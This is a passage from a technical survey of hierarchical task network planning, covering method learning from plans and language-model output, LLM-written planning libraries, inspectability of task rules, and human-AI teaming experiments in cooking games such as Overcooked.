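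A language model also judged how each skill had affected the run. In 65.7% of cases the skill gave the agent a procedure to follow, such as an order of steps or a checklist, while in only 4.5% it supplied facts the agent lacked. This is encouraging for HTNs because a method contains an ordered breakdown of a task.

The quality of the experience affected whether the learned skills helped. On one benchmark, GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded 59% of the time without skills, 75% with skills from five successful runs and 52% with skills from five failed ones. The skill writer also had to know which runs had failed. With skills written from three successes and two failures, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75% if the skill writer saw the outcomes and 40% if it did not, compared with 50% without skills. Learning from experience therefore depends on a reliable test of success, which someone has to build.

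Agents choose skills less precisely as the library grows. When Jiang and colleagues increased the number of available skills from 5 to 100, the share of skills agents used that were right for the task fell from 29.6% to 3.3%. The agents often still found the right skill, but they also opened many others. Similar skills cause more confusion than large numbers do. When a search program ranked 100 skills by how well their descriptions matched the task, its first choice was right 84.1% of the time if the other skills were chosen at random, and 53.4% if they resembled the right one.

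The agents' success on the tasks hardly changed as the pool grew (36.4% with 5 skills, 39.3% with 100), perhaps because related skills also helped. However, Song and Wei (2026), in *More Skills, Worse Agents?*, found that pass rates fell in larger libraries. They attribute the drop mainly to agents choosing the wrong skill, and find that the longer text agents have to read has almost no effect. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, agents searched 34,000 real skills, and in the hardest settings they did little better than with no skills. Jiang and colleagues had guaranteed that the collection contained a carefully written skill for the task, but those settings did not.

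An HTN planner has far fewer options to choose from because it considers only methods that fit the current task and state, so a thousand methods for other tasks do not add to its options. But each method needs the right task name and preconditions. Langley divides learning into finding the hierarchy, deciding which methods share a task name, and finding the conditions. He calls the conditions the weakest link.

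### Learning from recorded plans

In *HTN-MAKER*, Hogg, Muñoz-Avila and Kuter (2008) showed how to find a method's conditions by working backwards through a plan that succeeded. A compound task is normally just a name, so the program first needs a definition of what counts as accomplishing it. People supply this as annotated tasks, which are task names with preconditions and effects. For "make beef burger", the effect is that the beef order has been served. People also supply the operators and some example plans, which an ordinary planner can generate.

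Hogg (2011), in *Learning Hierarchical Task Networks from Traces and Semantically Annotated Tasks*, gives the full procedure:

1. Replay the plan from its starting state to get the state after each step.
2. Go through every unbroken stretch of the plan, covering the shorter stretches inside a long one before the long one itself.
3. For each stretch, look for annotated tasks whose preconditions hold before it and whose effects hold after it.
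4. For each such task, work backwards from the effects to find which steps contributed and what had to be true at the start.
5. Save the result as a method.

The backward step, known as goal regression, keeps a set $g$ of facts that still need an explanation. If a step $a$ adds any of them, the program replaces the facts it adds with the facts it needs:

$$R(g,a) = (g \setminus \text{eff}^+(a)) \cup \text{pre}(a)$$

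If the step adds none of them, $g$ stays the same and the step is left out of the method.

Take a kitchen plan in which the cook fries the beef, chops a lettuce for the next order, stacks the beef on bread 1 and serves it. Working backwards from the effect of "make beef burger" gives:

| Step, last one first | Needed fact that it adds | Facts needed before it |
|---|---|---|
| (effect of the task) | | beef order served |
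| serve | beef order served | beef burger |
| stack-beef on bread 1 | beef burger | cooked beef, bread 1 |
| chop | none | cooked beef, bread 1 |
| cook | cooked beef | raw beef, bread 1 |

The program leaves out chopping because it contributed nothing to this burger. It then replaces "bread 1" with a variable, so the method applies whenever there is raw beef and some bread, and its steps are cook, stack-beef on that bread, and serve. This is the plain method from the earlier kitchen with an added check for bread. The handwritten version checked only for raw beef, so with no bread left, a planner would simulate the frying before detecting the problem. With the learned version, the planner rejects the method immediately.

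HTN-MAKER can also treat a task it has already explained as a single step. Because it processes short stretches first, it will already have learned that serving is enough if the burger is ready, and that stacking and serving are enough if the beef is cooked. It can therefore learn "cook, then make beef burger" and "stack-beef, then make beef burger". With these methods, a cook can take over a burger that a teammate has half finished. HTN-MAKER can learn higher-level tasks the same way. If the effect of "fill orders" is that both orders have been served, the program can explain it by the two burger tasks and infer that the task requires raw beef, a lettuce and two breads.

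Steps can be grouped in many ways. Hogg shows that a two-move plan in a toy blocks world can yield five different methods for the same task. One of them breaks the task into itself and changes nothing, which can trap a planner in an endless loop. Early versions of the program tried every grouping, but Hogg dropped this approach because redundant methods make the library harder for the planner to use and for people to read.

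With suitable settings, the learned methods provably achieve the effects stated for their tasks, and a finite number of examples is enough to learn methods for every solvable problem that the annotated tasks can express. In four of five deterministic test domains, planning with learned methods was much faster than planning without a hierarchy. Hogg also gave each method an estimated value and refined these estimates by reinforcement learning. In both domains tested, a planner that preferred high-value methods found better plans than ordinary planners that stop at the first solution.

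Goal regression identifies why a task succeeded but does not account for the tasks around it. From a plan with a garnished burger, HTN-MAKER would learn that the garnished method needs raw beef, a lettuce and bread. It would not learn to leave the lettuce for the next customer, so the planner would still have to backtrack. Langley describes a similar gap in learned methods for building a tower of blocks, which can specify that A goes on B and B on C but not which to stack first. Rules about order are also hard to learn when tasks are defined by their effects. If every recorded cook serves the beef burger first, the program cannot determine whether that order is required or just a habit.

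Conditions learned from a single example can also be too specific. Programs that compare many examples find more general conditions, but they need more data. *Learning to do HTN planning* (2006) describes one such program, HDL, which starts with no information about the methods and learns them from an expert's plans. In most cases it needed no more than about 200 plans to learn the full set of methods. With half the plans it needed, it usually learned methods that solved over three quarters of the test problems.

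All of this assumes that the records are complete and the operators correct. Zhuo, Hu and colleagues (2009) relaxed both assumptions. Their program, HTN-learner, starts from observed decomposition trees, which show how each task broke into subtasks, and does not need to know every fact in every state. It learns the preconditions and effects of the operators as well as the preconditions of the methods. It treats each possible precondition or effect as a yes-or-no question and uses the records to constrain the answers. For example, if stack-beef needs cooked beef and the kitchen started without any, some earlier step must have added it. A solver then looks for the answers that satisfy the constraints with the greatest total weight, so the program can tolerate a few contradictory records.

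A later system by Zhuo and others used partly observed plans and annotated tasks instead of the trees. *Online Learning of HTN Methods for integrated LLM-HTN Planning* (Xu and Muñoz-Avila, 2025) reports that, in this system, learning operators and methods together was more effective than learning the methods first and the operators afterwards.

### Learning from a language model's answers

Xu and Muñoz-Avila learn methods from a language model's answers instead of recorded plans. They extend ChatHTN, a planner that works like SHOP until it reaches a compound task with no applicable method. It then prompts GPT-4-turbo for a sequence of primitive steps, giving it the annotated task, the operators and the current state. If the steps can run and produce the task's stated effects, planning continues. Their extension also uses goal regression to learn a method from those steps.

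Suppose the library has no method for the lettuce burger, and a call to the model returns a plan to chop the lettuce, stack it on bread 2 and serve. Regression gives two conditions, a lettuce and bread 2. Replacing the particular bread with a variable gives a method that works for any bread. The next lettuce burger needs no call to the model, even if the rest of the kitchen has changed. Storing the plan itself would help only if the same situation came up again. A call takes several seconds, while applying a method takes a few hundred nanoseconds.

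Xu and Muñoz-Avila tested this in two simulated domains:

- **Logistics:** three trucks and an aeroplane move five packages between three cities, in plans of roughly 50 to 80 steps.
- **Search and rescue:** a drone scans an area and carries five survivors to safety one at a time, in plans of roughly 20 to 50 steps.

The experiments used a complete set of methods written for each domain, with methods removed one at a time, and ran ten random problems three times each. Learning consistently reduced the number of calls, though the results appear only in bar charts, with no overall percentage. A problem with five survivors suggests the scale of the saving. If the method for rescuing someone is missing, the planner without learning has to ask five times, once per survivor, while the planner that learns needs one call if the first answer is right. The planner that learns also solved at least as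 many problems, and sometimes more, because every extra call was another chance for a wrong answer.

The experiment deleted the learned methods after every problem, so it measured only reuse within a problem, not the value of a library that grows over months. A lasting library would probably save more calls. It would also keep wasteful methods, because the check covers a task's effects but not the number of steps.

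Both versions did badly when the missing method was at the top of the hierarchy, because the language model then had to write the whole plan, often dozens of steps, without an error. GPT-4-turbo is now an old model, and a current one would surely do better. The learner is also limited to storing fixed sequences of primitive steps, so an answer that rescues two survivors becomes a method for rescuing exactly two. To rescue three, the planner has to query the language model again. HTN-MAKER avoids this by using tasks as subtasks, and Xu and Muñoz-Avila suggest borrowing its approach.

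### Language models as authors of whole libraries

In a more ambitious approach, the model writes everything, including the operators. Puerta-Merino, Núñez-Molina and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a General Framework for HTN Modeling with LLMs*, built software for this and tested it with Gemini 2.0 Flash on 2,270 problems from PlanBench, a planning benchmark written in English. For each problem, the model filled in a template describing the actions and the goal, plus the tasks and methods in hierarchical mode. The software converted the answer into a planning file, in HDDL or the non-hierarchical PDDL, and gave it to a planner. The model had one attempt and could not correct errors.

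| Outcome | Non-hierarchical (PDDL) | Hierarchical (HDDL) |
|---|---|---|
| Software could read the answer | 33.4% | 39.8% |
| Planner accepted the file | 20.3% | 1.3% |
| Planner found a plan | 17.7% | 0.75% |

The two modes started out about equal, but nearly all of the hierarchical files then failed to load in the planner. This is partly because PlanBench describes every action in detail but gives no breakdown of tasks, so the model had to invent the hierarchy. Formatting also played a large part. In hierarchical mode, the software could read none of the 600 answers about stacking blocks, but it could read 423 of the 600 answers about the same puzzle with disguised names.

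A planner may find a plan even when the file is wrong. In one example from Puerta-Merino and colleagues, a method for moving a block to the table omits the step of taking it off the pile, and the planner still finds a plan. No automatic test can establish that a file describes the intended task, because a correct file may produce a plan that differs from the reference plan, and a wrong file may produce one that matches it.

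*Multi-Pass LLM Compilation for HTN Domain Authoring* (Jacopin and Takahashi, 2026) describes a system that writes an HTN whose primitive tasks call real software tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard interface between models and tools. Writing such a library requires getting the operators and methods right, specifying how the result of one step feeds into the next, and tying each step to a tool. These jobs tend to get muddled in a single prompt, so the system works in stages, as a compiler does. It makes three passes and checks the output of each before starting the next.

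The resulting files passed all the quality checks with both Claude Sonnet and the smaller Claude Haiku, while files produced without the staged instructions passed about 48%. The staged runs also used fewer tokens. Haiku followed the three passes less consistently than Sonnet, but its output was as good.

That is a strong result from a small test, with one example domain and three runs per configuration. It cannot be compared with the 0.75% from PlanBench because the models, tasks and measures all differ. Still, checks between stages should help elsewhere too, and experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest the same. When a language model proposed new skill programs during training, their system added only those whose code ran and that a second model approved. Search accuracy reached 60.3%, only slightly above the 59.3% of a library that never grew. It fell below 49% with only one of the two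 checks, and to 36.3% with neither. A library that grows without checks can be much worse than one that does not grow. Lin and colleagues' system, which has a model revise its task rules after each burger game, faces the same risk.

### What people still have to supply

Each route leaves a different part of the work to people:

| Work | People supply | The system produces |
|---|---|---|
| Hogg and colleagues | operators, annotated tasks, example plans | methods |
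| Zhuo and colleagues | records of how tasks broke down, with some facts missing | operators, preconditions of methods |
| Xu and Muñoz-Avila | operators, annotated tasks, most of the methods | missing methods |
| Puerta-Merino and colleagues | English description of the actions, start and goal; a template | operators, methods and the problem itself |
| Jacopin and Takahashi | software tools, checks between passes | operators, methods, start states, links to tools |

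Annotated tasks give the most benefit for the effort of writing them. Stating that "make beef burger" means the order has been served takes one line, while listing every way to make the burger takes many. Hogg therefore argues that the effort is trivial compared with writing methods. Operators take more work, and mistakes in them spread because goal regression copies an operator's preconditions into every method that uses it. If the preconditions of "cook" omit that the stove must be on, no learned method will include it either.

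Every program that learns from plans also needs a vocabulary of facts, such as "raw beef" and "cooked beef", which people usually choose. Langley counts the invention of new symbols among the field's open challenges. If the vocabulary has no symbol for burnt beef, a program can't learn to avoid serving it, however many recorded plans it is given. A language model that writes the whole file can invent the missing symbol, but the symbol is useful only if something can detect when it is true. A video game already tracks whether the beef is burnt, whereas a robot needs a camera and a way to recognise burnt beef.

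## What can be read from a task network, and whether reading it helps

When a program learns a library of methods, the person responsible for it has written only a small part of the rules. Researchers often say that this person can still "inspect" the library, which can mean predicting the agent's next action, explaining why the agent chose it, or spotting a fault before it occurs. These abilities are separate, since a reader may predict an action without knowing the reason for it, or know the reason but miss a mistake in it.

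### Three tests in one kitchen

One example is a kitchen with two orders, one raw beef, one lettuce and two breads, where the file lists the garnished method for the beef burger before the plain one.

The first step is easy to predict because both methods start with cooking the beef. The cook then stacks the beef on bread, though someone reading the file from the top would expect her to chop the lettuce. SHOP has already simulated the garnished burger, found no lettuce left for the other customer and switched to the plain method. To predict this from the rules, the reader has to repeat the search. Reading the finished plan is much easier, since it lists all six actions before the cook moves. People can get a similar preview of a neural network by running it in a simulator, if they have one. An HTN's operators already serve as a simple simulator, but neither preview is reliable if a human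 teammate does something unexpected.

A reader can use the planner's record of its choices to answer many questions about why a step is in the plan. *Lose the Order, Keep the Hierarchy* (2026) defines this record, the decomposition tree, as having the initial task at the root and the executable steps as leaves. Reading up from "chop" shows that the cook chops the lettuce to make the lettuce burger, and makes the burger to fill the orders. A planner can also store causal links, which record that one step supplies a condition a later step needs. For example, chopping supplies the chopped lettuce for stacking. *User-Centered Planning* describes a planner that combines task networks with such links and can justify any step a user questions.

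The tree contains only the choices the planner kept, so it does not show why the cook left the beef burger plain. To explain that, the planner must log the options it abandoned, or try the garnished method again and report what goes wrong.

Suppose the library has lost its plain method. A careful reader can find the fault without running anything. The garnished method uses a lettuce, the lettuce burger needs one, and "fill orders" puts the beef burger first, so with a single lettuce the second order must fail. Each of these rules is reasonable by itself, so the reader has to connect all three. A missing condition is harder to see. If the operator for cooking omits that the stove must be on, the file is still consistent, and a reader will notice the omission only by thinking about how stoves work.

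### The argument for inspectability, and where it is weak

The argument has four premises:

1. The rules determine what the agent does.
2. The rules use terms that people already understand, such as "chop" and "lettuce".
3. A person can follow how the rules combine.
4. A person who can follow the rules can predict the agent's actions, explain them and find faults.

The rules only partly determine behaviour. If the kitchen has a second lettuce, both beef methods lead to a complete plan. SHOP picks the garnished burger because its method comes first in the file, while a planner that minimises the number of steps picks the plain one, whose plan has six steps instead of seven. The rules fix which plans are legal, and the search picks one of them, perhaps using a heuristic that nobody has read. Planners also differ in how they decompose tasks. According to *An Overview of Hierarchical Task Network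 Planning*, most early planners used a single structure for both primitive and compound tasks, and it is not always clear how they carried out the decomposition. Reading the plan avoids most of this problem for one situation, but it reveals little about what the agent will do in the next.

A familiar name for a compound task can mislead readers, because the name has no effect on the plans. Renaming "make lettuce burger" to "wash the dishes" throughout the file would leave the plans unchanged. The risk is greater when a language model writes the methods, since it can easily give a faulty method a sensible name.

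One remedy is to state what each compound task needs and achieves, then check its methods against that statement. *More than a Name?* (Bercher, Höller and colleagues, 2016) surveys several such checks. The weakest requires, among other things, that each effect stated for the task is also an effect of some step in the method. Suppose the author states that "make beef burger" results in a beef burger. The plain method passes because stacking produces a burger, even though the next step serves it and no burger remains when the task ends. The check catches obvious mistakes but can still accept a misleading description.

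Another remedy is to compute the effects from the methods. For "make beef burger", a program would find that the task always serves the beef order and may use up a lettuce. If this is noted beside the task, and "needs a lettuce" is noted beside the next one, a reader can see the possible conflict without opening either method. Olz, Lodemann and colleagues (2025), in *An Extensive Empirical Evaluation of Inferring Preconditions and Effects of Compound Tasks*, tested such programs on 26 sets of planning rules from competitions. Exact answers are as hard to compute as plans, and some runs had not finished after 15 days. A fast approximation ignores whether each step can run. Wherever exact answers were available, it found all the preconditions of compound tasks, but only 64% of the facts that a task is guaranteed to make true. In most of the rule sets, few of a task's possible effects were guaranteed,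 so an accurate summary of a task will often list mostly effects that it may have.

*Towards Improving the Comprehension of HTN Planning Domains* (Olz, Wierzba and colleagues, 2021) directly tested whether people can follow the rules of an HTN. It showed 200 people with programming skills a small HTN for a robot arm that draws letters by moving between nine positions. After a short tutorial, participants marked which positions the arm would have visited once it had drawn an L or a U. Half of them also saw computed preconditions and effects, which gave the answers for the L directly. The median participant made 6 mistakes with this help and 8 without it, a small but statistically significant difference. About two thirds reported trouble understanding or completing the task. Better training would surely help, and someone who maintains a library for months would learn its conventions. But this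 HTN had only one kind of executable step, so the result suggests that casual readers would struggle with larger libraries.

Size makes reading harder still. The hierarchy helps by letting people stop at the level of detail they need. *Generating Instructions at Different Levels of Abstraction* (2020) uses an HTN planner to produce instructions that name either a whole task, such as building a bridge, or the steps inside it. *Using human knowledge awareness to adapt collaborative plan generation, explanation and monitoring* describes a robot that uses its planner's tree to fit explanations to what its human partner knows about each task. These techniques help someone who has a question about one plan, but they help less with faults that arise between methods, like the one with the lettuce. A library of 300 methods contains 44,850 pairs. A program can discard the pairs that share no facts,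 but nobody will read all the rest.

Finally, the lowest level may be unreadable. "Fetch an onion" can be the name of a trained neural network, and its operator then specifies the intended result but not the route. In a narrow kitchen the route often matters to a teammate, who may know the cook's goal and still collide with her.

### Does seeing the policy help a human teammate?

Being able to read an agent's rules may not help people work better with it. Paleja and colleagues tested this with 50 people aged 18 to 32, mostly engineering students, who each played *Overcooked* with an AI partner. In four of the five groups, the partner followed a decision tree. Each branch tested a yes-or-no feature of the kitchen, such as what a cook was holding, and each leaf gave probabilities for macro-actions. The researchers trained trees with 256 leaves by reinforcement learning, then removed redundant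 branches.

| Group (10 people each) | Partner | Player sees the tree | Change between rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit | tree | yes | player edits the tree |
| Adapt | tree | yes | partner trains for five minutes on a model of the player |
| View | tree | yes | none |
| Hidden | same tree as "View" | no | none |
| Network | neural network | no tree to see | none |

The researchers trained the neural network with fictitious co-play, which pairs an agent with varied partners, in this case 96 saved at different skill levels from 32 training runs. Each person played four rounds in Forced Coordination and four in Optional Collaboration, the kitchen where sharing ingredients helps but is not required. The researchers told participants to aim for their best score in the last round.

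The "View" and "Hidden" groups played with the same tree, so comparing them isolates the effect of reading it. Seeing the tree brought no measurable gain in either layout. But with ten people per group, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.3 standard deviations, which is very large, so a modest benefit could easily have gone unnoticed. There was also little to read, because the pruned tree for Forced Coordination had only two leaves, and therefore a single yes-or-no question, and the one for Optional Collaboration had three leaves.

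Being able to change the tree helped in one layout. In Optional Collaboration, the "Edit" group scored higher in the last round than the "View" group, and both the "Edit" and "Adapt" groups improved significantly over the four rounds. In Forced Coordination, no group improved significantly. The "Edit" group's scores fell after the first round but later recovered, and several of its members eventually beat the best scores of the "Network" group. Paleja and colleagues suggest that these teams were still working out how to cooperate and might have kept improving with more rounds.

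The neural network did better overall. In Forced Coordination, its group had significantly higher best scores than every group with a tree. In Optional Collaboration, it beat all of them except the "Edit" group, where the difference was not significant. But the trees started out weaker. Before the study, Paleja and colleagues had measured each agent's average score with its simulated training partner:

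| Layout | Tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Forced Coordination | 315 | 403 |
| Optional Collaboration | 171 | 295 |

The network's advantage with people may therefore come from better training, and is little evidence on whether readable policies make worse teammates. The researchers' failure to train a tree that matched the network is still a drawback of the tree. But the network was not an impressive teammate. In Optional Collaboration, every group scored well below the 408 points of the scripted pair that shared ingredients, and even with its own training partner the network had not reached the 306 points of the pair that worked separately. A scripted pair never has to adjust to a hesitant human, so 408 may be too much to expect from a mixed team. Still, a few hand-written rules achieved a benefit from sharing that the training methods did not.

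In the Optional Collaboration layout, people who already knew decision trees scored higher, while video game experience made no significant difference. Ratings of the editing interface averaged 58 (standard deviation 28), on a scale where the researchers counted scores above 75 as good and below 35 as poor. In the same layout, the "Edit" group found the collaboration more fluent than the "Adapt" and "Hidden" groups did, and their opinions of their partner did not differ significantly from the "Network" group's.

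These trees are not HTNs. A small tree is easier to use for prediction than an HTN because the reader follows one branch from the current state to an action, without simulating a search. But it has no compound tasks, so it does not show that the cook is fetching an onion as part of a particular order. The study provides little evidence about whether this kind of explanation would help.

### Partners that announce what they are doing

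Agents with named subtasks can tell a teammate which one they are working on. Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) tested this in *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, where XAI stands for explainable AI. In their agent, one neural network, the manager, picks from twelve subtasks with readable labels such as "place onion in pot", and other networks carry them out using skills that people can't read. The researchers turned the manager's choices into short sentences. Updates at every timestep overwhelmed players in a pilot, so they limited the agent to at most one update every six seconds, for instance when a player was in its way or when it switched subtask.

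In the main experiment, 38 people played four 80-second rounds in Counter Circuit. Fourteen received no explanations, 14 saw them as text and 10 heard them. Players with explanations averaged 114 points and players without them 125, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.136). Players with explanations improved more from round to round, by 9.3 points against 4.6, but that difference was not significant either (p = 0.087). The sample could detect only large effects.

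The one clear effect of spoken explanations was that people felt less of a bond with their partner. On a seven-point scale, the average was 3.2 for players who heard explanations, 4.3 for those who read them and 4.7 for those who had none. The synthetic voice may be partly responsible. Fernandes and Sardinha attribute the weaker bond to the agent not doing what it said it would. The manager chose a new subtask ten times a second, so it could abandon the one it had just announced. One player noticed that the agent would announce one task and then do another. Several players in the text group didn't notice the messages until late in the session, so they may have been less disappointed.

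An HTN agent could do better here because its plan specifies what comes after the current step, and the agent follows it until something makes it replan. A cook could announce "I'll do the beef burger, you take the lettuce one" and then keep to it. In a fast kitchen, though, a human partner may make the agent replan so often that its announcements become just as unreliable. Neither this experiment nor Paleja and colleagues' study tested an agent that commits to a plan.

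Earlier experiments suggest that the benefit depends on the person's experience. Fernandes and Sardinha describe a 2021 *Minecraft* study, also led by Paleja, whose agent followed a hand-written hierarchical policy and so resembled an HTN more closely. Novices did better when the agent reported its current status, but not when they saw its full decision tree. Experts did worse with explanations. Participants still gave higher ratings to agents that explained their behaviour, so such ratings are weak evidence that explanations help.

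Named tasks may be more useful when the agent is unreliable and the person has time to think. In *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems* (2022), novices received advice from a system that sometimes recommended poor actions, and they performed better when each recommendation came with the subgoal it served. An HTN planner already has this information, because a step's subgoal is the task above it in the decomposition tree. For example, someone who knows that a lettuce burger is next can spot the error more easily if the advice is "Chop the lettuce for the beef burger" than if it is only "Chop the lettuce."

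An agent's moves can be predicted without a readable policy. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* (2024) trained a separate network to predict a partner's next moves in *Overcooked* and showed the predictions to the player. This improved coordination even though the partner was a black box.

People also do not need to read an agent's rules to benefit from simple ones. In *A Comparison of Heuristic, Human-Sensitive, and Self-Play DRL Policies*, bin Kamruddin, Lam and colleagues (2026) had 62 people herd simulated cattle with one of three artificial partners, which differed only in how they chose which animal to chase. One followed a few rules that the researchers had derived from human play, one was a network trained by self-play, and one was a network trained alongside the rule-following agent. Teams with the rule-following partner behaved most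 like pairs of humans, and teams with the self-play network behaved least like them. This partly follows from the design, since the rules imitate human habits. Still, it suggests that a partner is easy to anticipate when it acts as a person would, whether or not anyone has seen its rules.

A program can also read a policy. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) stores an *Overcooked* policy as explicit branches of text, which a language model reviews after games. In Cramped Room, the model traced a weakness to one branch, which could send the cook for a dish while the pot still needed attention. The fault had already lowered the score by then, but tracing it to a specific rule made it possible to repair.

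## Changing the library, and what a change can break

Once someone has traced a fault to a rule, the obvious next step is to change that rule. A library is editable if a small change to its text can produce a wanted change in behaviour without affecting other behaviour. Leaving other behaviour unchanged is the harder part. Changing a single character in almost any program will change what it does, but people will find damage elsewhere only if they also check behaviour they did not mean to change.

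An added precondition might stop a cook from garnishing a beef burger with the last lettuce while another customer waits for a lettuce burger. The edit is good only if she still garnishes burgers when lettuce is plentiful and makes everything else as before.

### The alternative: retraining a network

A neural policy has no single rule to edit, so a designer has to change the reward or supply new examples and then continue training. This may alter weights that other behaviour depends on.

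Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2025), in *MEAL*, measured forgetting in the game *Overcooked*. They trained cooks in a series of randomly generated kitchens, for 100 million timesteps in each, and then tested them in all of the kitchens. A score of 1 means as many soups as one cook working perfectly alone could deliver. In the easiest kitchens, cooks trained on one kitchen after another, with nothing done to prevent forgetting, averaged 0.05 at the end, so they had forgotten almost everything.

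Methods that protect old skills did far better. The best, PackNet, reserves and freezes part of the network for each kitchen, and had an average score of 1.75. Methods that penalise changes to weights that mattered in earlier kitchens also preserved old skills, but their cooks learned new kitchens more slowly than cooks trained from scratch. With one such method, the average score fell from 1.60 after 10 kitchens to 0.23 after 100, because the accumulated penalties left too little freedom to learn. A variant that lets old penalties fade scored 1.55 after 10 kitchens and 1.45 after 100. With plain training, a cook trained with eight partners in turn also forgot the earlier ones.

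PackNet shows that changes to a network can be confined to one kitchen, but it does not address changing a single habit within that kitchen. The network also needs the kitchen's identity to use the right part.

*Dynamic Agent Skills* notes that skills stored in weights can change only at the pace of training. In these small kitchens, training time is a smaller obstacle than the amount of experience needed, since 100 million timesteps took about two minutes on one powerful GPU. A rule can change after a single game, but that much training equals 200,000 games of 500 timesteps, which is feasible in a fast simulator and impossible with human partners.

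### A language model that edits the rules after each game

Lin and colleagues tested such a system, CoWork-X, in their burger kitchen. Two cooks share one HTN, stored as a Python file that the Pyhop planner runs. The file represents the kitchen as counts of ingredients and finished burgers, without positions. Its operators prepare an ingredient, assemble a burger or serve one, and each type of burger has a method. Separate code handles walking and other basic moves. Both cooks see the whole kitchen but cannot send each other messages.

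The starting file is deliberately faulty and scores −60. Its check for whether an ingredient is available always returns "yes", and its operators leave the state unchanged. Its only method is for the beef burger, and it goes to assembly without preparing anything.

After each game, a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, receives the current file, the original, the best one so far and a history of recent versions. It also receives a log with three kinds of information:

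- each error, with its location and the state of the kitchen for two timesteps before and after;
- any stretch of 100 timesteps in which a cook did nothing;
- a breakdown of how often the cooks prepared, cooked, served and so on.

The model then writes a new file, and both cooks use it in the next game. If the file fails validation, the model gets up to three more attempts. If an edit makes things worse, the model can restore the best earlier file.

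Lin and colleagues describe the updates as patches, but the model outputs the whole file each time. Its instructions tell it not to change the original names or basic elements, and showing it the current file discourages radical changes, though nothing forces an edit to be small.

They compared CoWork-X with three agents that call a language model during play. ReAct alternates written reasoning with actions, and Reflexion adds written lessons about what went wrong earlier in the game. The third, from Zhang and colleagues, combines a state machine with a model that reflects on the game and infers the partner's intentions. The table gives average scores by block of ten games, and costs per game that include the repairs between games:

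| Agent | Games 1–10 | Games 11–20 | Games 21–30 | All games | Seconds | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 12.5 | −16.5 | 13.5 | 3.2 | 182.3 | 79,126 |
| Reflexion | −58.0 | −50.0 | −45.0 | −51.0 | 67.7 | 35,635 |
| Zhang and colleagues' agent | 3.5 | −10.5 | 25.5 | 6.2 | 71.0 | 30,090 |
| CoWork-X | 52.0 | 109.0 | 128.0 | 96.3 | 160.3 | 22,117 |

Play accounts for only 2.6 of CoWork-X's seconds and none of its tokens. The rest is repair.

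Lin and colleagues report 5.9 points per thousand tokens, but their table gives 96.3 ÷ 22.117 = 4.35. Their figure of 0.92 points per second should likewise be 0.60. The corrected score per thousand tokens is still about 21 times that of Zhang and colleagues' agent. If the repairs stopped once the file was good enough, each further game would take 2.6 seconds and use no tokens.

### How far to trust the scores

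The averages come from one run of 30 games per agent. In that run, CoWork-X scored between −60 and −40 in its first four games, then jumped to 160 in the fifth. So four repairs took the file from useless to good, and the low average for the first ten games mostly reflects those first four games.

From the fifth game on, 21 of 26 games scored between 90 and 180, with an average of 159. The other five scored −40 or −50, about as badly as the starting file. They were games 8, 17, 20, 25 and 29, so the failures did not become rarer. Lin and colleagues attribute most of them to exploratory edits that the model later undid. The rollback copy limits such damage to about one game but doesn't prevent it, because each new file is used in the next scored game without being tested. Testing a new file in ten practice games would take only 26 seconds, compared with about 158 seconds for the repair itself.

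The comparison agents could not carry anything over between games, so their flat scores are unsurprising. The experiment shows that an agent whose file improves between games beats agents that start afresh each time, but it does not show that an HTN is the best thing to improve. A model that revised an ordinary program after each game might have done just as well. Zhang and colleagues' agent also scored at least 100 in six of its 30 games, so its main weakness was inconsistency.

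Lin and colleagues also did not test a policy trained by reinforcement learning, so their results don't show whether task rules beat a flat policy. They did not test hand-written rules either, though the best file the model produced is short enough for a programmer to write. In Zhang and colleagues' single-player tests, a hand-written state machine outscored every language model.

Results also varied with the model that did the repairs. Lin and colleagues ran eight models five times each, with ten repairs per run, and counted a run as successful if scores settled above 120. The two Gemini models and GLM-4.7 each succeeded in four of five runs, while GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-v3.2 each succeeded in two. Qwen-3-235B's scores stayed around −60. These models are all old now, and current ones would probably fail less often.

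Qwen failed because its file referred to a variable called `beef_fresh_count`, which the game does not have. The code treats a missing variable as zero, so the file always recorded that there was no fresh beef, which made preparing beef impossible. A mistake like this may not cause an error message. A reader who knows the game would spot it, but the name would seem sensible to anyone else.

### Two edits, and a test of the second

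Lin and colleagues print two of the edits that Gemini 3 Pro made. The first fixed the model's earlier mistake of adding a step to prepare a plate. The game has no plate ingredient, so it stopped with an error that listed lettuce, beef and bread as the valid ingredients. The model deleted the step, and the score rose from −40 to 100. No game in the 30-game run scored 100, so this edit comes from another run. The fix was easy because the error message identified the faulty item.

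The second edit concerns cooperation. The file treated bread as available if there was at least one piece. With one piece left, both cooks could count on it, and whoever arrived second could not assemble a burger. The log recorded the failure and suggested that the partner might have used the ingredients. The model changed one number in the check:

```
if ingredient == 'Bread':
    return state.bread_count > 1    # previously > 0
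```

The score rose from 160 to 180, a difference of one delivered order. Orders arrive at random, so a single pair of games proves little. The full 30-game run is stronger evidence. Its only step from 160 to 180 came between games 15 and 16. No earlier game scored more than 160, and ten of the 15 games from game 16 on scored 180. If the printed edit was made at that point, it probably helped, although the model made other edits in those games too.

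This is the best example so far of what editability promises. A person can read the new rule, understand why it is there and change it back. But the number 2 is right only for a particular situation. In the best file, a method uses this check to decide whether to fetch more bread before assembling a burger. Working through the code gives these outcomes:

| Situation | Check for at least 1 bread | Check for at least 2 breads |
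|---|---|---|
| Two cooks about to assemble, 1 bread | one cook fails | both fetch more bread and succeed |
| One cook about to assemble, partner idle, 1 bread | she assembles at once | she fetches bread she does not need |
| Three cooks about to assemble, 2 breads | one cook fails | one cook fails |
| One cook about to assemble, 1 bread, no more to fetch | she makes the burger | she goes for bread that is not there |

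With three cooks the old fault returns, because all three see two breads and pass the check. In general, $n$ cooks who check at once need at least $n$ breads, and even that is safe only if each takes no more than one before the others assemble. A cook who checks the bread and then cooks beef may find that her partner has meanwhile made two burgers and used up the bread.

The new rule wastes a trip when the partner is idle, because the file has no information about what the partner is doing and the rule applies either way. The problem is worse when bread can run out. The operator for fetching bread has no precondition, so the planner treats more bread as always available. This may be true of the game, but in a kitchen with a fixed supply the last bread would go unused.

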